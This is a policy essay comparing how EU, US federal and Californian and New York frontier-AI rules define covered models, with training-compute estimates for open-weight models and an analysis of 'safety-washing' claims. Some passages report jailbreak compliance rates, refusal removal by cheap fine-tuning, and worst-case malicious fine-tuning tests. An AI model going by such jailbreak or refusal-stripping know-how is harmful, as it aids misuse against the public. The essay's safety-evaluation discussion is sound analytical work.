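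Meta also does not license Llama 4 to people and companies based in the EU. A provider may verify its users' identities, but under the guidelines it may not unfairly discriminate by country of origin. Meta's other terms are easier to defend, since the requirement to display "Built with Llama" is attribution and the list of forbidden uses might count as safety terms. Llama 4 still does not qualify for the exemption, so Meta must provide full documentation.

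Meta is probably still the provider of Llama 4 in the EU, though it could argue that it has no duties there because it has kept the model off the EU market. Under the guidelines, a developer that clearly and unequivocally excludes its model from the EU is not the provider, and a company that brings the model in anyway takes over that role. Meta's exclusion is incomplete because its terms let Europeans use products that companies elsewhere build on Llama 4.

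Llama 3.1 405B, the biggest Llama model that anyone can download, would not be exempt even under a more generous licence. Meta trained the model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

*Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) compared more than 45 text and image systems on 14 aspects of openness, including the training data, documentation, licence and means of access. It found that many systems that developers called open source were "open weight" at best, and that many developers withheld information about the training data. The paper calls this open-washing and warns against treating a single feature, such as the licence, as proof of openness. The EU's test uses more than one feature, but a developer can pass it while disclosing only a summary of the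 training data.

A later assessment, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, grades companies on what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the index also changed some of its questions and added companies. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, scored 95, so a company can both release weights and disclose a lot about its models.

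Open-washing misleads people about how open a model is, rather than how dangerous it is. It becomes safety-washing if a company argues that its model is safe because outsiders can inspect it, while withholding what they would need to see. For example, outsiders might want to know whether the training data included detailed work on making viruses more contagious.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1 in numbers

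DeepSeek has used much simpler licences than Meta. *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese model families, Qwen and GLM, spent two years releasing models under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licences, which allow unrestricted commercial use. R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, has an MIT licence. The remaining question for the EU is whether R1's compute triggers the presumption of systemic risk.

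DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts with 37 billion active parameters that it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3's estimated training compute is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of the one in California and New York. The European Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, which multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for V3's main training phase. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the chips could have performed at most 9.5 × 10^24 operations, so the first estimate implies that they ran at about 35 per cent of their peak, which is plausible. Even at 50 per cent, the figure the Commission assumes in its examples, V3 would be below half the EU's threshold.

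DeepSeek made R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5 per cent of what V3 had needed. Because R1 started from V3's weights, R1's total compute includes V3's, but it is still only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek trained six smaller models on R1's outputs, starting from existing Qwen and Llama models, and published them with "R1-Distill" in their names. This is probably why some commentators mistakenly describe R1 itself as a distilled model. For models like these six, the annex to the Commission's guidelines explicitly lets the developer leave out the compute used to train the parent, although the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge described the rule the other way round.

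What the developer must count is the work of generating the training examples, and that is cheap. A model needs about two operations per active parameter to produce a token, so ten billion tokens from R1 would take

2 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^10 ≈ 7.4 × 10^20 FLOP

or less than a hundredth of the 10^23 at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. If someone has already published the examples, the developer need not count even that. Almost none of the large model's compute therefore appears in the small model's total. The Commission could still designate such a model, but it would have to notice the model first.

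### The strongest open-weight models of 2026

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was probably the most capable open-weight model when Moonshot published its weights in July 2026. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked it third among developers' best models, behind two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A LessWrong essay, *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, was less favorable and estimated that K3 trailed the closed frontier by about six months, and by at least four.

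K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104 billion for each token, according to a reader's comment on the essay. Without a confirmed figure for the training data, one can only turn the formula round and ask how many tokens would bring K3 to the EU's threshold:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13, or 16 trillion tokens

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on twice that many, 33 trillion tokens. With the same number, K3's total would be 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. To reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Moonshot would have needed 160 trillion tokens, which is hard to believe. A guess in an earlier comment gave K3 only 65 billion active parameters, and at that size it would reach the EU's threshold after 26 trillion tokens. On either parameter count, K3 is most likely a model with systemic risk in Europe but not a frontier model in California.

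K3 would not qualify for the EU's exemption even with less compute, because its licence restricts commercial use. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* reports that a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can resell K3 as a cloud service. The earlier Kimi K2 licence, reproduced in Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), only required large commercial users to display the model's name. That is arguably attribution, so K2 had a better claim to the exemption. Other Chinese developers have also become more restrictive. Park's *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses* reports that small models released this summer used the MIT licence, while large ones came with revenue limits.

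Below the threshold, the EU exempts some permissively licensed models from some obligations, which makes the increase in obligations at the threshold much larger for them. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total were just short of 10^25 FLOP, and DeepSeek met the conditions for the exemption, the company would need only a copyright policy and a data summary. If the same model's total were just above 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek would have to meet every obligation in the right-hand column of the table.

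Compute thresholds tend to miss open-weight models because the companies with few chips, which have to train efficiently, also have a reason to publish their weights. Other firms can then supply the hardware to run the models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. European and Canadian developers are in a similar position under the American rules, since Schwab and colleagues place both Mistral AI and Cohere below 10^26 on estimated compute.

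Small training runs can still produce widely used models. In July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The Commission could cite that reach to designate any of them.

### Open weights in American policy

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* is the US government's main study of the subject, published in July 2024 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The NTIA advised against restricting open weights at that time, but asked the government to gather evidence and prepare to act if it showed greater risk. It judged openness by marginal risk, the risk that publishing the weights adds beyond what closed models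 and other technology already pose.

This is the right comparison, but it is easy to misapply. The baseline should be what an attacker can actually get a closed model to do, which depends on how well its safeguards work. Even if a closed model can find software flaws as well as an open one, publishing the open model may add risk, because the closed model's owner can refuse to help with an attack or cut off the attacker's account.

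In January 2025 the Commerce Department went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department rescinded the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. The rule exempted published weights, which made some sense because an export licence can't do much about a file that anyone can download. China's draft export controls contain a similar exemption for technology already public through open-source releases. But a company could have avoided the American rule by publishing its weights, and foreign governments could then have downloaded them.

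The state laws have no such exception because they do not address open weights. An open model above 10^26 FLOP would have the same status as a closed one, and a distilled model would at most raise questions under New York's clauses on distillation. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to addressing open weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the bill's controversial requirement that developers be able to shut down a model fully, which none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains. For open weights, this requirement could have worked only on copies that the developer still controlled.

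Technology companies now want the federal government to be similarly restrained. In July 2026, more than 20 of them signed an open letter against broad restrictions on open weights (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). On competition, the signatories argued that restrictions could push more users towards Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). OpenAI signed too, although its most capable models are closed.

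### Openness as a safety claim

The letter also argued that open-weight AI can "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. The claim has some merit. Anyone can test a downloaded model for as long as they like without the developer's permission, and defenders can run it on private systems that they would never connect to an outside company. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, reported that an updated version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals. The American models it used for comparison complied with 8 per cent.

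That result also illustrates the case against open weights. DeepSeek could make its next model more resistant, but it could not fix the copies that people already had. The European Commission's power to order a recall has the same limit. A provider can switch off a hosted model, but it can do little more with an open one than remove its own download page. The duty to protect a systemic-risk model from theft also serves little purpose once the developer has published the weights.

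The LessWrong essay found no explicit safeguards against misuse in K3, and argued that relying on any would be foolish because someone would remove them once the weights were public. It gave one writer's guesses about the release: about a 10 per cent chance that people would regret it, and about a 2 per cent chance that it was a rather serious mistake.

Much of the disagreement is about how much time closed weights give defenders. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on narrow cyber tasks before K3, compared with six to ten months a year earlier. If that is about right, a closed developer's safeguards give defenders roughly half a year to fix the systems a new model can attack. This could be enough time to repair a web browser, but probably not the control system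 of a water plant. Companies can therefore truthfully claim that keeping their weights closed improves safety, but the benefit shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

The existing definitions make it easier to make a hollow claim about an open model. A provider of an exempt model can truthfully say that EU law treats its release as ensuring a high level of transparency. If the provider offers that as evidence that the model will not help with a cyberattack, and the model will, the case meets all three elements of unintended safety-washing. A provider might also advertise how often its model refuses dangerous requests, a figure that could be accurate for the model as published but irrelevant to anyone who has retrained it. Moonshot's announcement of K3 is not an example of either claim because, according to the essay, it contained a great deal about benchmarks and almost nothing about risk.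 The gap in K3's case is between the duties that probably apply in Europe and anyone's willingness to enforce them.

Refusal rates don't show how dangerous an open-weight model could become if a malicious user retrained it, but a developer can test for this. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes such a test, in which OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before its release in August 2025. Even after this training, the model was less capable in these fields than OpenAI's closed model o3, and added only slightly to the biological abilities of existing open models. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the model, so a charge of safety-washing over this test would largely fail. OpenAI reported 2.1 million chip-hours of training for gpt-oss-120b, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP if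 the chips ran at 50 per cent of peak speed, as the Commission assumes. This is well below the thresholds in both the EU's presumption and the American state laws, so neither would have required the test.

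## US federal policy: from a compute threshold to voluntary agreements

The 10^26 threshold in the American state laws comes from *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. While in force, the order required companies training the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the weights from theft, and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. It did not ban any model or require permission to release one.

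### Two definitions in one order

The order's main definition was of a "dual-use foundation model". According to the think tank CNAS (2023), such a model had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests.

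This definition describes the danger more directly than most legal definitions do, but it was hard to apply to a reporting duty that began before training. Even after training, experts might disagree about what "high levels of performance" means. The order therefore set a second, interim test for who had to report. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23. The Commerce Department was supposed to replace these figures with permanent technical conditions and keep them up to date.

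Companies also had to report data centres capable of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run would reach the threshold for models in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

In practice chips run well below their peak. At the 35 per cent implied by DeepSeek-V3's figures, the run would take about a month.

The two definitions did not cover the same models. CNAS gave GPT-4 as an example of a dual-use foundation model under the order, but Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is about a fifth of 10^26. The interim threshold was for the next generation of models, while the EU's threshold of 10^25, which legislators settled a few months later, also covered the current one. A higher threshold was reasonable for getting early notice of new abilities, but it makes less sense as a permanent boundary between dangerous and harmless models.

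The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model can become very good at biology without using compute to learn other subjects. It would have covered the largest version of the protein model ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale kept on its own servers, but by the formula's estimate it would have missed the small version that anyone can download.

The Commerce Department proposed permanent conditions in 2024 but never finalized them. The interim figure so remained in use after the order that introduced it had ended, first in the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule and then in the state laws. Neither the rule nor the state laws included the capability definition, which explained what the figure was for.

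### The June 2026 order

For more than a year after the revocation, the federal government focused more on stopping state regulation than on frontier models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI rules, followed in March 2026 by a proposal for a single national standard. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), attitudes changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

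In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, leads the testing, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Trump then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier over concern that a similar policy might weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

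The new order applies to "covered frontier models", a category with no public threshold. Agencies must develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and use it to set the capability threshold (Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models qualify, after consulting other security officials, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

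The order's definition combines measured capability with designation by an official. This avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, because a model as efficient as DeepSeek's could qualify even if its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. The definition is also narrower than the 2023 one. Of the three dangers listed in 2023, only hacking counts towards coverage, so a model could be excellent at designing pathogens and still not be a covered frontier model.

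Under the framework, developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would be within the order's terms. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days.

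Agencies had to design the framework by 1 August, but the government has not published it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to release the text. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because developers could train their models to do well or badly on known questions, but it is harder to see why the public shouldn't know what a participating company has agreed to do.

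### Licensing by another name

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, a think tank. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

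In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that these events amount to licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress likewise treats the July approval as formalising a system in which the government decides when the public gets a frontier model. The argument does not depend on the wording of the June order, because companies will hesitate to refuse a request to delay a release if the government can force another company to take its models down.

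Participation under the order is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House also denied in a social media post that it was conducting oversight of AI models, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise says the order stops short of formal licensing, but describes it as an expansion of voluntary oversight.

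The administration is right about the text, but its critics describe more accurately what happened that summer. Still, "licensing" makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. An applicant for a licence normally knows the criteria, receives a decision with reasons and can appeal. OpenAI received a request and later an approval, but outsiders don't know the basis for either. According to CSIS, OpenAI once advocated licensing for powerful models, though it presumably had published criteria in mind.

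### "Tested by the government"

A developer that takes part can now announce that the US government tested its model before release. Such an announcement would meet the first two elements of unintended safety-washing, because it is a true claim about safety. The third element depends on whether the testing helped reduce the risk of cyberattacks, which is the risk the June order addresses.

It could have done so with GPT-5.6. A restricted launch gives the chosen partners time to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get the same model. If they used the time that way, a charge of safety-washing against OpenAI would fail, even if OpenAI had advertised the testing heavily, but it would succeed if the testers only recorded a score and nobody changed the model, its safeguards or the defences of likely targets. The results are not public, so outsiders can't yet tell which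 happened.

The most tempting exaggeration is to turn "tested by the government" into "found safe by the government", which is ordinary misrepresentation unless the government really reached that conclusion. A subtler claim is that the NSA has decided a model is not a covered frontier model. Customers might think this means the model isn't dangerous, when it means only that the model isn't good enough at hacking to be covered. The claim would be true but badly misleading for a model with dangerous abilities in biology, which the 2023 definition would have covered. It still wouldn't count as safety-washing under the three-part test, because the June order was not written to deal with biology.

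### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also lists oversight by company boards.

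The Accord applies to the companies that signed it, so identifying them doesn't require counting operations or running a benchmark. But a company can stay outside it by not signing. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, for example, have made no such commitments to the White House, so the Accord doesn't cover them, however capable their models become.

The name is also misleading, because "super intelligence" here means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the new term but did not change the legal definition of AI. That definition dates from a 2020 statute and covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans, so it includes spam filters.

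Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a machine that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, treated it as still to come when they wrote in early December "as we approach superintelligence". A signatory's advertised "super intelligence safety team" may work on today's chatbots. Listeners who know the researchers' older meaning could conclude that the company has a way to control machines much smarter than its staff, but nobody has yet shown how to do this.

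### Auditors before standards

On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of an accord that *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Semafor, calls "nonbinding". The companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January. Reuters gives 31 January as the date for the minimum standards.

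Each company should therefore have an auditor a month before there are minimum standards for the auditor to apply. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules that the company did not write. An AI auditor starting on January 1 could check a company's practice against the company's own safety framework or the auditor's own idea of good practice, so two auditors might reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

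In early January, a signatory that has met the deadlines can truthfully say that it has signed the Accord, formed a safety team, hired an outside auditor and missed no deadline. It can't truthfully say that it meets the Accord's minimum standards for internal controls if those standards don't exist yet, or that it has been "independently audited" until an auditor has finished an audit.

The claim "We meet the Accord" is somewhere in between. It is arguable in January because the company has done everything due by then. But if the company uses the claim to reassure customers that, for example, its model won't carry out cyberattacks, hiring an auditor who has not yet examined anything has done nothing to reduce that risk. All three elements would be present, though the Accord is a promise rather than a law. This could happen without anyone planning it. The task force might have put the auditors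 first because hiring takes time and experienced auditors may help write better standards.

The same sentence could mean much more a few months later if, for example, an auditor finds that a company does not monitor some of its internal AI agents and the company starts monitoring them. The Accord would then have reduced a risk, whatever its legal status. Whether the charge of safety-washing is fair depends on work the auditors have yet to do.

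There may not be enough qualified auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a proposal for similar assessments depends on a private industry of assessors that would have to be built from scratch. If a company hires, pays and briefs the auditor while the standards are still unsettled, the auditor is also one of Edelman's intermediaries, who help decide what compliance means. In a letter to Senate leaders two weeks before the Accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that audits must be mandatory as well as independent, because companies decide how far voluntary commitments go.

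### How the federal bills define their scope

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but members have proposed four that would replace voluntary commitments with legal duties. The earliest, the Great American AI Act, is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Its main duties would apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to a news report syndicated by ArcaMax. These companies would have to publish safety frameworks, and in exchange the draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock called it the best federal proposal so far on frontier safety, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of the loss of state laws.

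In July the frontier rules returned in a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July text defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition does not mention distillation. The bill sorts developers into tiers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) summarises their duties.

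| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; commission a yearly audit |
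| Very large frontier developer | As above, but over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Undergo assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

The July bill's financial test would cover some companies that the June draft missed. A developer with $200 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years is large under the bill but not under the draft. However, a company must meet both financial conditions, so one that spends $20 billion on AI but has no revenue would not count as a large developer. It would have no duty to publish a safety framework, even though outsiders may know least about companies that keep powerful models to themselves.

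The bill would also let a Commerce Department official adjust the thresholds, but only upwards. The official must aim to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. The upward-only limit conflicts with this aim, because as training becomes more efficient, covering equally dangerous models would require a lower threshold. The limit prevents an official from extending the rules to small firms, but it also makes the definition less accurate each year.

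Another definition could produce hollow claims even when the bill works as intended. The licensed verifiers would check for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Consider a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. If the verifier simply multiplies probability by damage, the expected loss is

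0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

Any model with anticipated benefits above that amount would pass, and a popular chatbot could easily exceed it. The company could then truthfully announce that a federally licensed verifier had found its risk mitigation acceptable. Most people would probably conclude that the risk was very small, even though the model might have passed because it was very useful.

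The bill gives its verifiers a stronger reason to be careful than the Accord's auditors are known to have. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it passed turns out to fall short, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. The yearly audit for large developers is weaker because it checks whether a company followed its own framework. Federal minimum requirements would, however, limit how lax that framework could be.

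The bill treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. It excludes harm from information already available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not use this exclusion by pointing to another chatbot that gives the same instructions. This avoids some of the trouble with the EU's idea of risks specific to the most advanced models. But for weapons, the bill counts only assistance "that is not publicly available", and a developer might argue that instructions from a downloadable model are public. The drafters should probably repeat the phrase "other than a foundation model" in the weapons provision.

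By December, Trahan had revised the bill and there were two stronger ones. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released, making the administration's informal practice law. "Approved by the government" would then have a legal meaning, though how strong it was as evidence of safety would depend on the standard for approval.

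The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, differs most in when it applies. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capability and require human oversight of AI research, so some duties would apply before there was a finished model to classify. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the technology covered only as "frontier artificial intelligence". The precise definition will matter a great deal, because a developer just outside it would avoid the testing and any possible capability limits or oversight requirements.

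MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verifiers, while SAFE relies on the government's own staff. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers, but warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity allows. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of its requirements would not bind companies until July 2028.

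## California, New York and Illinois: which models the state laws count

While Congress debates its bills, the only American statutes on frontier models come from California, New York and Illinois. All three define a frontier model in almost the same words, but only California's law is in force so far. It grew out of SB 1047, a bill with stricter duties and a similar threshold, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

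SB 1047 would have covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on average cloud prices. It would also have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the copy of the bill in the AGORA database of AI laws. From 2027 a state agency could have adjusted the compute thresholds but not the $100 million, according to Inside Global Tech. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm.

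In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. This is close to accusing the law, instead of a company, of safety-washing. Newsom was right that the bill left out small models, but that is a reason to add rules for them or to be clear about what the law omits, not to leave the large ones alone.

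Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold and no duties for developers that have only smaller models. In the findings at the start of the bill, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that California may then need another law.

### The two tiers of SB 53

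AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The law covers frontier developers regardless of revenue, but large ones have more duties.

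| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer with lower revenue | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report for each new frontier model | Basic facts only | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and none about following its framework |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
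| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty for violations | None | Up to $1 million each |

Some secondary sources misstate the scope of these laws. An article in the National Law Review described New York's law as applying to frontier developers with revenues above $500 million. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, wrote that the Illinois law covers models that generate more than $500 million a year, which also confuses a model's revenue with its developer's. Gluck writes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that neither law is meant for small developers, although he correctly notes that transparency reports are compulsory for every frontier developer.

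A start-up with a model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP and $50 million in revenue could break the law by relying on such a summary. It would face no fine under SB 53, because the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The New York and Illinois penalties for these duties have the same limit. The mistaken summaries are therefore more accurate about which developers the states can fine than about which developers the laws cover. Under California's whistleblower rules, however, a safety employee who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size.

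The lower tier's transparency report also has to give only the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. None of these facts shows whether the model is dangerous. A start-up could publish all seven and announce that it has released the transparency report required by California's frontier AI law. If it offered this as evidence that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, when in fact it can, the case would meet all three elements of unintended safety-washing. The ban on misleading statements might apply, but it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

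SB 53 counts the compute of the original training run and of any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it after release. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that retrain or fine-tune frontier models to check whether they have become frontier developers themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's definition, which matches California's.

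Most developers who modify an existing model probably have not used enough computing power to count as frontier developers in California or New York. Both states define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. Read literally, this counts only the modifier's own compute. A company could then take an open-weight frontier model, remove its refusals with 10^20 operations and release the result without any duties under either law. The EU's one-third rule leaves a similar gap.

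### What New York removed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The December text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also included any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The amended text drops the $100 million floor and the distillation clause and uses California's definition instead.

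Removing the $100 million cost floor broadened the law, but how much depends on the price of computing. If a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second runs at half that speed and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10^26 operations would take about 56 million chip-hours and cost $112 million. At that price, the floor would have excluded almost nothing. If the price halved, a model would have needed about 1.8 × 10^26 operations to reach the floor.

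The other changes to the definitions narrowed the law. It no longer covers distilled models below 10^26. The December definition applied to any AI model above the threshold, while the amended one applies only to foundation models, which must be general in their output and adaptable to many tasks. A specialised biological model would now fall outside the law at any size. The December version also identified large developers by their spending on training, so a company that spent billions on frontier models and sold nothing would have had the full set of duties. The amended law puts such a company in the lower tier.

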